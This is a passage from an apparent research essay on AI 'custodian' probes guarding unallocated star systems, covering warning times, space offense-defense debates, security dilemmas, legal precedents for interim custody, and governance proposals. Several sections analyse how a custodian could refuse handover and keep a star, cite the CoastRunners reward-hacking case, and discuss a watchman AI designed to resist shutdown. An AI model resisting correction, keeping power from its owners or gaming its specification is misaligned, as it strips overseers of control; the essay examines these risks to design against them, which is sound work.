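In the Sun's neighbourhood, roughly 700,000 stars lie within 360 light-years of any one star. A sleeping seed that needs 40 years to build up its defences would not be ready in time for a rival coming from any of them at 90% of light speed. It could be ready for a rival coming from nearly anywhere at a tenth of light speed.

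In the first millennium, most rivals would come from the probe's home system. In the 100-light-year example, the probe would have 100 years of warning if a rival from home travelled at half the speed of light, but only 11 years if it travelled at 90%. A seed that takes 40 years would have plenty of time in the first case and far too little in the second.

All these figures assume that the custodian sees the launch, which it may well not. Launching a 31-tonne craft at half light speed takes about 4 × 10²⁰ joules, which a Sun-like star emits in about a millionth of a second. If the launcher spread that energy over a day and lost only a little as heat, it would be very hard to pick out against its star. If the custodian misses the launch, the warning starts when it first notices the craft, and L in the formula becomes the distance at that moment. For a craft first seen one light-year out, the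 custodian has a year at half light speed, 41 days at 90% and less than four days at 99%.

A rival that has to stop at its destination must brake, which may reveal it sooner than a projectile, which doesn't brake. If the rival slows steadily from half the speed of light over ten years, the light from the start of the burn arrives seven and a half years before the craft does.

Outposts help only by detecting rivals farther away. An outpost's message travels at the speed of light, so the custodian gets the same warning as if its own telescopes had seen the craft at the outpost's distance. To get 40 years of warning of a rival travelling at half the speed of light, the custodian would need outposts 40 light-years away, around other stars.

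For rivals launched from home, the custodian can use fewer resources by relying on warnings from the Solar System. Observers there can notice a launch that would be invisible from 100 light-years, and their message reaches the custodian together with the light of the launch, so no warning time is lost. The arrangement fails if the rival controls the transmitters or can forge the message. A false alarm would also make the custodian start building when no rival was coming.

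### The argument over war in orbit

Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space, though all their evidence comes from satellites near Earth. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to take territory to what the defender has spent on its forces. Brian Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, applies such ratios to orbit. The 24 satellites that GPS needs would cost about $11.9 billion at current prices, and in one experiment a $420 radio jammed the GPS signal to a drone at close range. In 2008 the United States spent $40–60 million to shoot down a satellite that had cost hundreds of millions.

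Goodman, a US Space Force major, adds that cheaper launches and refuelling in orbit will make attackers more mobile, while better tracking will leave defenders fewer places to hide. He calls space offence-dominant, meaning that attack is easier there than usual, though not necessarily easier than defence. Kleitz (2025) goes further in *In Defense of Space Offense*, arguing that orbit has none of the nearby supply bases, concealment and fortified positions that make defence strong on land, so defending there means counterattacking at once.

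*The future of war in space is defensive*, published in The Space Review, argues the opposite, drawing on the Prussian theorist Clausewitz. It holds that a defender can choose a strong position and wait for an attack, provided it has prepared with spare satellites, hardening, decoys and the ability to manoeuvre. The article concedes that the satellites now in orbit cannot do this. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that US security officials were debating whether to put offensive weapons in space or only defensive systems.

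A custodian has most of the defensive advantages that Kleitz says are lost in orbit. Its supplies are close by, it can hide in any of many icy bodies, and its attacker has to cross light-years. Its swarm, if it has one, is vulnerable in the way GPS satellites are. The collectors are thin, numerous and easy to break, and a few hits on a complete swarm could start the chain of collisions that Lacki describes. A rival that wants the swarm for itself has reason not to attack it, but one that only wants to deny it to others does not.

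The cost ratio also depends on whether the swarm itself counts as part of the defence. If it does, defence takes far more material than attack, because even a swarm capped at one ten-millionth of the starlight vastly outweighs a rival's 31-tonne craft. If the swarm belongs to the owners' escrow anyway, defence adds only some lasers and telescopes.

### Arms that frighten the neighbours

Arming a custodian can make its star less safe because of what the political scientist Robert Jervis described as a security dilemma. A state that fears attack buys weapons, and its neighbours arm too because they cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence. The first state is then more afraid than before, and a war that nobody wanted can follow. As Goodman summarises him, Jervis thinks how strong the dilemma is depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell defensive weapons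 from offensive ones. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone when defence is easier and its weapons look different, but even peaceful states have reason to strike first when attack is easier and all weapons look alike.

The dilemma is worse between stars because signals take years to arrive. Two custodians ten light-years apart each see what the other was doing ten years ago, and a question and its answer take 20 years. In that time, an industry that doubles every year grows about a millionfold, so a cautious neighbour would have to prepare for what the other could have become by now. On Earth, rivals calm each other by inspecting weapons and making small concessions in turn, but both methods need quick replies.

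A custodian that wakes on a false alarm would look, from a neighbouring star, exactly like one preparing an attack. Even telescopes, the mildest response in the table, carry some risk. Goodman argues that better tracking helps attackers find their targets.

When the same spacecraft can serve peaceful or hostile purposes, it is hard to tell what its owner intends. In 2021 a Chinese satellite took hold of a dead navigation satellite and towed it out of the way. The same craft could tow away a working American satellite, and US commanders listed it among the threats they face. Goodman notes that China and Russia have nearly identical fears about an American space plane. CGSR (2025), a security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, advises the United States not to build separate space systems for offence and defence. That may save money, but observers could not then tell whether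 a system was meant for attack or defence.

Equipment a custodian builds for peaceful use can also serve as a weapon. A cargo launcher can throw a 31-tonne projectile at half the speed of light, with the energy of 100,000 one-megaton bombs. Millidge observes that the lasers he imagines differ little from the equipment for sending power between stars in peacetime, so building them is not a sign of hostile intent, though it doesn't prove good intent either.

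Goodman suggests that powerful weapons with short range and little mobility, such as land mines and fortifications, look defensive. A laser's range can also be limited, because it depends on the width of the transmitter. Suppose a charter limits the custodian to transmitters one kilometre wide and to one ten-millionth of the star's light. At one light-hour, the beam makes a spot about 1.3 kilometres in radius and is five billion times as intense as sunlight on Earth. At ten light-years, it is weaker than sunlight on Earth. The laser would therefore threaten a rival's ship nearby but pose little danger to neighbours.

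Many small transmitters working in step can act as one wide one, so the limit on transmitter size would also have to cover their spacing and whether they can synchronise. Neighbours ten light-years away would need telescope arrays tens of thousands of kilometres across to check even the size of a single transmitter. They would also see any violation ten years late, and by then a custodian with working factories could have added more transmitters.

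Openness might help. A 2026 commentary on U.S. Space Command's website disputes that demonstrating weapons in orbit starts arms races. It argues that secrecy leads to miscalculation and that known capabilities with clear rules reduce it. A sender could publish its charter and let others inspect the probe before launch. But it could hardly publish where the seeds will hide, so openness conflicts with dispersal.

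Even weapons that everyone recognises as defensive would not show whether a probe's sender means to hand the star over to its rightful owners. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every state adopts defensive arms whatever its motives, so having them reveals little, and a state must make large concessions to prove that it means well. A sender would give its custodian short-range lasers and no launcher whether it meant to hand over the star or keep it, because lasers that can stop a rival's ship at one light-hour can also stop the rightful owners' ship.

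## How custody can turn into the custodian's own power

Equipment other than lasers can be used against owners as well as rivals. Where defence has the advantage over attack, a custodian strong enough to keep rivals out of a system can also keep out the people it is meant for.

The ratio that Glaser and Kaufmann use to measure war on Earth shows how general the problem is. Let k be the force an attacker has to bring for each unit of force the custodian has, so that k is above 1 when defence has the advantage. A custodian with force D can hold out against anyone who brings less than k × D. If the strongest rival the sender expects could bring R, the custodian needs

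D = R / k

and owners who want to remove a custodian that refuses to leave need more than

k × D = k × (R / k) = R

To overcome the custodian, the owners have to be stronger than the strongest rival the sender planned for, whatever the advantage of defence, because k cancels out. Suppose that rival could bring a million tonnes of machinery. The custodian needs 100,000 tonnes if k is 10 and 500,000 if k is 2, but the owners need more than a million in both cases. No published work seems to put the point this way. The owners need even more if the custodian has spare machinery, and at a k of 10 each spare tonne adds ten tonnes to what they must bring.

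Distance also gives the custodian time to prepare. In the 100-light-year example, news of the allocation reaches the star in year 1,100. If the custodian refuses to hand the star over, people at home learn of the refusal in year 1,200 at the earliest, and a force that leaves at once at half the speed of light arrives in year 1,400. By then, a dormant seed that started building when it refused and doubled its industry every year would have had a complete swarm for about 240 years. If its industry doubled only every six years, its machinery would still weigh more than half as much as the dwarf planet Ceres.

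The owners might win anyway. A government with a complete swarm of its own could overwhelm a single star, and the custodian's swarm would be fragile. Owners who smashed it would lose the machinery but keep nearly all of the star's future light. But somebody has to be willing to commit that much force to one star. Forethought raises this doubt about conquered galaxies, where punishing an aggressor might be difficult and take a lot of resources, and the neighbours would all prefer to stay out of it and strengthen their own defences. A person who was allocated a single star would probably have no swarm, and would have to persuade someone who did to help.

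Owners have the signing keys and the probe's blueprints, which rivals lack, but these help only if the custodian has not replaced the parts they apply to.

### Who might keep the star

The custodian might keep the star for itself, the sender might keep it, or someone might take it by capturing either of them. More activity at the star raises all three risks, but for different reasons.

| Level | Custodian | Sender | Captor |
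|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant seed | Has to start its factory first, which is a clear breach | Has a foothold but little to bargain with | Gets a small factory, if it can find it or forge a message |
| Collector swarm | Already has the industry and maintains its own locks | Can offer or withhold a working power supply | Gets that power supply |
| Armed guard | Can turn owners away and call them rivals | Can enforce its own reading of the allocation | Gets a defended base |

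A custodian can end up keeping a star even if it doesn't want power. Its charter has to specify when it should refuse an order, because a valid signature may come from a government that has fallen to a coup. If the custodian obeys every valid signature, it will hand the star to whoever steals the key, but if it may judge whether the signer is legitimate, it can conclude, sincerely or not, that nobody is. A dormant seed seldom has to make such judgements, while an armed guard makes them whenever a ship approaches. Owners who arrive with a disputed claim look much like rivals. An armed guard could also plan to keep the star and spend centuries doing nothing its charter forbids, until the owners arrive.

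Making a custodian more obedient shifts the danger from the custodian to its sender. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* argues that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, while AI aligned the way today's systems are follows its specification in the spirit its developer intended. The commenter doubts that a specification would simply tell an AI to follow all the chief executive's orders. Even so, such a custodian would serve the intentions of whoever wrote its charter, and those may not include giving up the star.

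The law also partly favors the sender. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory in space, but Haqq-Misra (2023) points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that a state keeps jurisdiction over whatever it launches. States must also supervise their private operators continuously, which would be difficult in this example because a question and its answer would take 200 years. The treaty lets states inspect one another's installations in person, but Haqq-Misra thinks that sending a representative to interstellar equipment may be infeasible. Other governments would therefore struggle to find out whether a sender's custodian was preparing to hand over control.

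A sender can keep a star without breaking any rule by letting the talks drag on. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligent AI that would keep the peace on Earth while people negotiate what comes next. One reader replied that the terms for ending this arrangement depend on what happens if nobody agrees to end it. If nobody agrees on who gets a star, the probe's custody continues, which benefits the party the custodian answers to. That party has a reason to block any allocation that would give it less than it already has, and a stronger reason if the star has a working swarm.

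The same proposal advises against naming the United States and China in the rules for amending its watchman, because both may matter little in 10 or 100 years. A charter that made its sender the final judge of the allocation would lock in that choice for a thousand years.

A captor could be a faction that takes over the sender, a thief with the signing key, or a rival that subverts the custodian on site. Captors will try harder when they stand to gain more. If a sender uses one key for every probe, a single theft could give the thief control of a thousand stars. At the armed level, the loyal part of humanity would then face a thousand defended systems.

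### A trading company with an army

The nearest precedents are remote outposts on Earth. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* uses the history of colonial settlements to consider which kind of authoritarian rule is most likely to form in human settlements in space. The English East India Company may be the most instructive case for custody, because it started as a trading company with guards and later became a government.

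Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. It kept warehouses with resident merchants on the Indian coast, first at Surat and later at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta, and a charter of 1661 let it build forts and make war on non-Christian rulers. A ship took about six months to reach India, so a letter and its answer took a year at best. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, observes that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. Messages to the Company's posts in India took about twice that long, and a message to a custodian 100 light-years away would take at least 100 years, or 400 times the three-month delay.

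For its first century and a half, the Company was too weak to be dangerous. It had a few hundred guards, and when it went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, it lost and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees. That changed in the 1750s, when it expected war with France and strengthened its fort at Calcutta to defend itself. Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, ordered it to stop. It refused, and he took the city in June 1756.

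Robert Clive brought troops from Madras and retook Calcutta in January 1757. At Plassey in June, his roughly 3,000 men faced an army of about 50,000. Most of that army never fought, because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had made a secret agreement with the British. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab, and Clive received £234,000 for himself. The campaign took less time than a letter to London and a reply, so the directors could not have approved or stopped it.

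In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. From then on, the Company used Indian taxes to pay the soldiers who protected its right to collect them. It had about 3,000 regular troops in 1750, 26,000 in 1763 and 67,000 in 1778. Estimates of its troop numbers in the first years of the 1800s range from about 150,000 to 260,000.

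London tried to regain control when the Company ran short of money and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 lent it £1.4 million, put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta and made the directors show the government their correspondence from India. The Act also barred the other settlements from starting wars without Bengal's consent, except in an emergency or on direct orders from London. In 1775 Bombay made a treaty with one side in a Maratha succession dispute without that consent, and a war followed.

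Events at Madras in 1776 come even closer to a failed handover. The Company had helped an ally seize the kingdom of Tanjore, and the directors ordered their governor, Lord Pigot, to give it back to its raja. After Pigot did so, a majority of his council, some of whose associates stood to lose money, arrested him. The directors ordered him restored to office, but he died in custody before the orders arrived.

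Parliament condemned further conquest in an Act of 1784, but Governor-General Wellesley conquered much more territory between 1798 and 1805. The Crown took over the East India Company's territories only in 1858, after much of the Company's Indian army had rebelled and 101 years after the Battle of Plassey.

A custodian would differ from the East India Company in several ways, some of which make it look safer. The Company existed to make a profit for its shareholders and never promised to hand Bengal to anyone. Its officers went to India to get rich. Engineers might be able to build a custodian with no such ambitions.

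In other ways a custodian is harder to keep honest than the Company was. The Company needed Indian soldiers, bankers and allies, all of whom could desert it, while a custodian makes its own workforce and needs no loans. Parliament could also threaten Company men, because they had families and savings in Britain and hoped to go home. It tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for seven years before acquitting him. A custodian has no home to return to. So the Company's history is better evidence of how distance and a real threat can turn guards into rulers than of what an AI would want.

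An AI can also go wrong without pursuing anything its makers would recognise as power. One well-known problem is specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners and rewarded it for its score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the AI drove in circles round a lagoon and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. A custodian trained to keep intruders out might likewise learn to keep everyone out. One AI playing a game is weak evidence about systems that engineers might build centuries from now. But the researchers could see the boat circling and change the reward, whereas nobody at home could correct a custodian in time.

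### Forethought's watchman

Forethought would deliberately put an unbeatable AI in every settled star system to avoid what it calls galactic anarchy, in which colonists go where they like and answer to nobody. A state on Earth can punish people after a crime, but in a galaxy-wide civilisation, news of a crime may take thousands or millions of years to travel. Enforcement therefore has to be local and prevent the worst acts. Forethought fears wasteful races for territory, colonies that cause suffering on a vast scale, and colonies that wipe out all the others. A colony might destroy everyone else by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light.

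The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent watchman. After the probe founded a colony, the watchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage there, meaning that nobody in the system could overpower it. It might have to monitor industrial growth and examine every new superintelligence to make sure it shared the watchman's aims or could not interfere. No probe could leave the colony's system without a copy of the watchman aboard. The watchman could also enforce contracts between people in different systems, which would let them trade even when they were too far apart to punish each other for cheating.

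The watchmen's code would be narrow, protecting property rights and forbidding anyone to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. The inhabitants would govern themselves in everything else. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or someone found a new way to destroy the universe, an update would go out to every watchman that a message could still reach.

A code with few rules can still be hard to write. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the AI Futures Project's supplement lists "What exactly are negatively-valenced experiences?" among the problems to solve before banning torture. The answer would determine much of what inhabitants may do, and the watchman would apply it by force.

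Forethought acknowledges that launching watchmen would lock in their code. It warns that code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral and social progress, while rogue actors will get around or rewrite code that is too thin or too easy to change. Surveillance would also have to be extensive and might cover every large industrial facility, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, although nothing would then prevent mass suffering inside each galaxy.

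The remaining drawback is that identical watchmen share their flaws, so a single bug would put every settled system in trouble at once. Sending several different designs would avoid that, but it would raise the chance that at least one was flawed, and one rogue system might be enough to destroy the rest. Forethought sees an inherent tradeoff between diversity and security.

Whether custodians should share one design or use several depends on how far a failure can spread. Suppose custodians hold 1,000 stars and any given design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. Using one design carries a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 stars. Using ten unrelated designs, each guarding 100 stars, carries nearly a 10% chance of losing at least 100 stars but almost no chance of losing them all. The average loss is ten stars either way. If a failed custodian can keep only its own star, most people would prefer variety.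 If it can launch probes and take its neighbours, ten designs make a general disaster about ten times as likely as one does. The calculation overstates the protection from variety, since designs from one laboratory or period would tend to share mistakes.

A custodian has to give up its power when a message arrives, unlike a watchman, which has to keep its power for as long as there is anyone to watch. Software that checks only whether a watchman's actions stay within its code would therefore do little to establish that a custodian will give up its power. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an AI for Earth that would resist shutdown or any change to its aims except through a procedure agreed in advance. A custodian needs the same resistance to avoid capture, but that resistance would also let it outlast its owners.

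Forethought would not give any present government such power. It thinks people will probably be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits, but it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that a watchman would enforce only the narrow code. An armed custodian needs guarantees at least as strong, because it would have the same advantage in its star system and would also hold other people's property.

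Forethought calls it imprudent to send probes first and watchmen later, because a rogue system might outrun or overpower a watchman that arrives late. A sender hurrying to beat rivals would be tempted to do this, launching custodians before anyone knows how to guarantee their behaviour. A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested a slower test, in which people's resources grow tenfold at a time inside the solar system and everyone studies what goes wrong before anyone leaves.

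### Stone's case for strong custodians

The best argument for giving custodians a great deal of power comes from Jordan Stone. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists dangers that could end a civilisation spread across a galaxy, including vacuum decay, hostile self-copying machines and superintelligent AI. He then argues that a civilisation of many independent star systems is almost certain to set one of them off. If each of N systems has a chance p of doing so in a century, the chance that at least one has done so after t centuries is

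P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

With 100 million systems and a chance of one in a billion per century for each, the total passes 50% in about 700 years.

Stone concludes that a governance system must be in place before interstellar settlement begins. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way such a disaster could happen, observe every activity that might lead to one and have the power to stop it. It would also have to collaborate with any aliens or integrate itself into their civilisations. Finally, it would have to be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid, so a custodian that met these conditions could never be removed. Stone remarks that several of the conditions together basically describe God, and admits that the result sounds very authoritarian.

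Toby Ord took the argument further in a reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Settling more places protects against local disasters, since survivors elsewhere can rebuild, but each new place is another possible source of a disaster that spreads. In his simple model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. The total risk per century falls to roughly seven in a million at about six planets, then rises, reaching about 63% at a million planets. Ord chose the numbers for illustration, and the model assumes that any surviving planet can restore the others.

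Other readers disputed Stone's premises. Lukas Finnveden expects AI to be very capable long before interstellar settlement gets far, which would leave time to develop solutions such as AI monitors that travel with the settlers. He also thinks technology probably favours defence, so a hostile civilisation or AI in one system need not doom the rest. Vacuum decay worried him more. But he noted that the survey behind Stone's 50% estimate concerned whether it was possible in principle, and that respondents gave much lower odds that anyone could cause it. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that advanced technology could deliberately trigger it at about 25%.

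In his reply, Avi Parrack says he long opposed strong space governance because it might lock in tyranny, but came to think that some is probably needed even if defence has the advantage. That advantage would protect a colony that practised torture as well as it protected everyone else. He hopes that future systems could separate the power to use force from the privilege of making decisions by giving the force to AI systems under tight constraints. A custodian should work this way, but the arrangement depends on the same guarantees Forethought wants.

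Stone has since become less sure of several points. In the 2025 essay he thought attackers would eventually win any interstellar war. His follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, leans towards defence and puts the chance that galaxy-ending dangers are real anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on the day. It also lists ways a powerful enforcer could go wrong, such as becoming corrupt, drifting from its original values or starting the disaster itself. A central authority that kept all the star systems aligned would be a dangerous single point of failure.

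Stone's argument gives less support to strong custodians at unallocated stars than it seems to, because it concerns independent actors, and a star with nobody living there has only one, the custodian. According to Stone's follow-up, disaster is inevitable when actors are powerful, numerous and free to diverge in their values. Arming a custodian or giving it a swarm makes it powerful, and sending one to each of many stars makes them numerous. If 1,000 custodians each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of breaking their charters during the waiting period, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one did.

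Ord's reply suggests a milder answer, which is to leave most settlements unable to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. His examples include uninhabited places that only harvest energy for a later project. A collector swarm in escrow qualifies if its locks hold. A dormant seed qualifies while it stays dormant, and a custodian that cannot copy its factory or launch probes qualifies even if it stops obeying.

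## What law lets a holder build and guard while ownership is disputed

Judges and diplomats have dealt with similar cases on Earth, in which someone holds a stretch of seabed, a bankrupt railway or a clifftop temple and wants to build on it or defend it before its ownership is settled. Their answers mostly agree that a holder may survey, repair and finish work already under way, but may not make permanent changes alone, fight over the property or gain title by working on it. Nearly all these answers depend on someone who can punish a holder for going too far, and no court can enforce its rulings on a probe 100 light-years away.

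### Drilling in disputed water

The most developed rules on building are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). It gives coastal states control of the fish and minerals off their shores and requires two states whose areas overlap to agree on a boundary. Until they do, Article 74(3), on the waters, and Article 83(3), on the seabed, require them to make "every effort" to reach practical temporary arrangements. Neither state may jeopardise or hamper the final agreement in the meantime, and the temporary arrangements do not affect where the boundary goes.

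The Convention does not specify which activities would hamper an agreement, but an arbitral tribunal addressed that question in *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007). Guyana had licensed a Canadian company, CGX, to look for oil in an area that both countries claimed. In June 2000 Surinamese patrol boats ordered the company's rig to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences, and it left.

The tribunal's test was whether an activity causes permanent physical change to the seabed. A state may survey a disputed area with sound waves, which leave the seabed as it was, but it needs its neighbour's agreement to extract oil or drill a test well. Guyana had therefore broken the Convention by preparing to drill, even though the tribunal's boundary then put the site on its side. Guyana should have sent Suriname detailed notice, let it observe, and offered to share the results and profits. Suriname had also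 broken the Convention by threatening force.

A custodian that surveyed its system and maintained its seed would pass this test, and one that took a planet apart would fail. Even a swarm capped at one ten-millionth of the starlight would fail, because building it uses up an asteroid about 25 kilometres wide, and the tribunal asked whether a change was permanent, not how large it was. Judge Jin-Hyun Paik later argued, in the dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, that permanence should not be the only test, and that the type of work, its place and timing, and how the state carried it out should also be considered. On that view, using up one asteroid among many might be acceptable.

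Ghana was already developing an offshore oilfield when Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop all work in the disputed area. In April 2015, within two months of the request, the chamber barred new drilling but let Ghana continue with the wells it had already drilled. The judges accepted that oil production would permanently alter the seabed, but they thought a complete stop would cost Ghana a great deal of money and leave equipment to decay, which could pollute the sea. Oil began to flow in August 2016, 13 months before the chamber settled the boundary, mostly in Ghana's favour.

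An exception for existing work rewards whoever starts early, and distance makes the reward much larger. An order sent in response to digging at a star 100 light-years away could not arrive until 200 years after the digging began. If the custodian started from a 500-tonne seed and its industry doubled every year, it would finish a complete swarm 141 years before the order arrived, and the exception would cover all of it.

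A ruling can go unenforced even where ships can easily reach the site. China built an artificial island of more than five square kilometres on Mischief Reef while an arbitration that the Philippines had brought in 2013 was pending. In 2016 the tribunal found that this had aggravated the dispute, irreparably harmed the coral and destroyed evidence of the reef's natural condition. China rejected the ruling and kept the island.

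The sea rules also depend on two neighbours knowing each other. Guyana could have notified Suriname, but a custodian has no one to notify because nobody has chosen the owners yet. The nearest substitute is for the sender to publish its building plans before launch and let every possible owner object.

### What a receiver may spend

A receiver is someone a court appoints to look after property while others fight over it in a lawsuit or creditors wait to be paid. Receivers are the closest thing to a custodian in ordinary law, since they don't own the property and act for whoever wins. English judges have long distinguished a receiver, who collects the rents and pays the regular bills, from a manager, who may run the business. Sir George Jessel explained in 1880 that a receiver who is not also a manager does not buy and sell. A court that wants the business to keep trading must therefore give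 someone a manager's powers as well.

In *Cowdrey v. Galveston, Houston and Henderson Railroad* (1876), the US Supreme Court ruled against a receiver who had overstepped in a way that a custodian might. He was running a Texas railway while its creditors sued over it, and he spent some of its money on defeating the city of Galveston's proposed subsidy for a parallel line. The Supreme Court refused to let him charge the railway for this. Without prior direction from the court that appointed him, a receiver could spend only what was essential to preserving and using the property. Fighting a competitor went beyond that, even though a competitor would have made the railway less valuable.

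A custodian that arms itself to stop a rival from landing is in much the same position, except that the railway's receiver could have asked the judge first. The custodian would wait 200 years for an answer, so its charter has to grant or refuse permission in advance, for situations its authors can only guess at. Receivers can sometimes act in an emergency and ask for approval afterwards, but they risk having to pay the costs themselves if the judge disagrees. Courts can also require them to give security, meaning money that they forfeit if they misuse the property. A custodian has no money to forfeit, and its sender can provide security only for as long as the sender exists.

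Preserving property can require changing it. If a ship under arrest is deteriorating, or costs too much to keep, an American admiralty court may order its sale and hold the money for whoever wins the case. The same reasoning would support storing energy from the heaviest stars, which burn out within a few million years, but it would be hard to apply to a Sun-like star, which lasts about ten billion years.

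### Soldiers around a temple

In 2011, the International Court of Justice considered the use of guards on disputed land. Cambodia and Thailand both had troops around Preah Vihear, an ancient temple on their border. The Court had ruled in 1962 that the temple stood on Cambodian territory, but the two states disagreed about how much of the surrounding land the ruling covered, and their soldiers fought there in February and April 2011.

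In July the Court ordered both sides to withdraw their soldiers from a provisional demilitarised zone of about 17 square kilometres. The zone was larger than the disputed area, so each side had to leave some land that was undoubtedly its own. Five of the 16 judges voted against the zone. The order allowed civilian guards to stay to protect people and property, and required both states to admit observers from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The soldiers left a year later, but the observers never took up their posts. In 2013 the Court ruled that Cambodia owned the whole promontory on which the temple stands. Fighting broke out on the border again in 2025.

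*Guyana v. Suriname* supports the same conclusion. The tribunal accepted that a state may use some force to enforce its laws at sea if the force is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary, but it thought the ultimatum from Suriname's patrol boats seemed more like a threat of military action. So a holder may police disputed property but should not station military forces there. On Earth, police and soldiers differ in their arms, training and orders. A custodian has one set of machines for both jobs, so only its charter separates policing from military action.

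A demilitarised zone works when everyone with soldiers nearby pulls back. At a distant star the custodian may be the only one there, and if it disarms while nobody else has promised anything, the first rival to arrive takes the star. The zone would therefore have to cover the places that rivals launch from. For a dormant seed that needs 40 years to build its defences, the zone would have to include about 1,000 stars if rivals travel at half the speed of light and roughly 700,000 at 90%.

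The zone would also need the consent of everyone it restrains. The Court could give orders about Preah Vihear only because both states had accepted its authority in the original case. A company that leaves the Solar System to escape such rules has not given that consent, and neither has an alien civilisation.

### Work that earns no title

In ordinary international law, looking after a disputed place helps a claimant win it. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded Ligitan and Sipadan, two tiny islands off Borneo, to Malaysia instead of Indonesia. Neither state had a convincing title by treaty or inheritance, so the judges looked at who had acted as a government there. Officials in British North Borneo, which later became part of Malaysia, had regulated turtle egg collecting and built lighthouses. A custodian that ran a star system for 900 years would have a far stronger record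 of governing it.

Courts disregard most of what claimants do after a dispute takes shape. In the Ligitan and Sipadan case, the judges would consider later acts only if they were a normal continuation of earlier ones and the state had not done them to improve its legal position. This rule does little to limit a custodian that builds before anyone else has made a claim, because there is no dispute yet.

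The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 solves the problem more thoroughly. Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. Under Article IV nobody had to give up a claim, but nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support, weaken or create a claim. The United States can therefore run a station at the South Pole, where several of the claims meet, without gaining territory or weakening anyone's claim. Article I forbids military measures, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers may help with research. Article VII lets the consultative parties, the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs, send observers to any station at any time.

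Inspection would not work at this distance, since an observer's first report from the 100-light-year star would take 300 years. Article IV would work better because it limits what the people deciding ownership can consider, and those people would be at home. If every possible claimant agreed before launch that custody and construction count for nothing in the allocation, no one would have to enforce the rule at the star. But the rule would remove only the legal reward for building. The custodian would still have the machinery, and a sender that had decided to keep the star would not need a legal title.

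Antarctica has also been easy to share because there has been little to take from it. Its stations depend on supplies from outside and cannot grow by themselves. States negotiated mining rules for much of the 1980s and adopted a convention in 1988, but it never came into force. In 1991 they instead agreed, in the Madrid Protocol, to ban mining except for scientific research. Under the same ban, a custodian could not mine material to build a swarm, or even to make replacement parts for its seed.

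### What the space treaties allow

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating a celestial body by claim, use, occupation or any other means. The treaty sets no limit on how far into space it applies, so it presumably covers planets of other stars. It restricts a custodian as well as a rival, because Article I lets all states explore and use space, with free access to every area of a celestial body. Holding a system so that nobody else can use it looks a lot like occupation, even if the holder means to give it away later.

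A custodian therefore has no clear legal right to keep rivals out. A rival breaks no rule by landing a factory on an unoccupied asteroid, and turning it away by force could put the probe's sender in the wrong. Self-defence might justify force against an attack on the probe, which still belongs to the state or company that launched it, but would be hard to stretch to a nearby asteroid. If the possible owners want a custodian to exclude rivals, they would have to agree on a new treaty that grants this right.

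Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests on celestial bodies, much as the Antarctic Treaty does in Antarctica. In the space between celestial bodies, it bans only the stationing of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. A custodian may not fortify an asteroid, but Article IV does not stop it from putting a laser in orbit around the same star. The legality of a launcher that can throw 31 tonnes at half the speed of light is less clear. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but a UN commission's 1948 definition included any future weapon with destructive effects comparable to those of an atomic bomb. A projectile with the energy of 100,000 one-megaton bombs would meet that definition, but senders would argue that the launcher was built for cargo and is not a weapon.

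Any state can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. A 1,000-year wait is about 17 times as long as the treaty has existed, and few governments have lasted 1,000 years.

### Who would own a swarm made from a planet

If an allocation gives a star system to a group of owners after the custodian has turned a planet into collectors, existing law might leave the collectors with the sender.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, presence in space does not affect who owns an object launched there, including one landed or constructed on a celestial body. This rule suits a Moon base that astronauts assemble from parts they brought, but it fits a collector badly, because nobody launched the collector from Earth and its maker may have assembled it in orbit, not on a celestial body. The treaty's drafters had no reason to consider objects made entirely from local rock.

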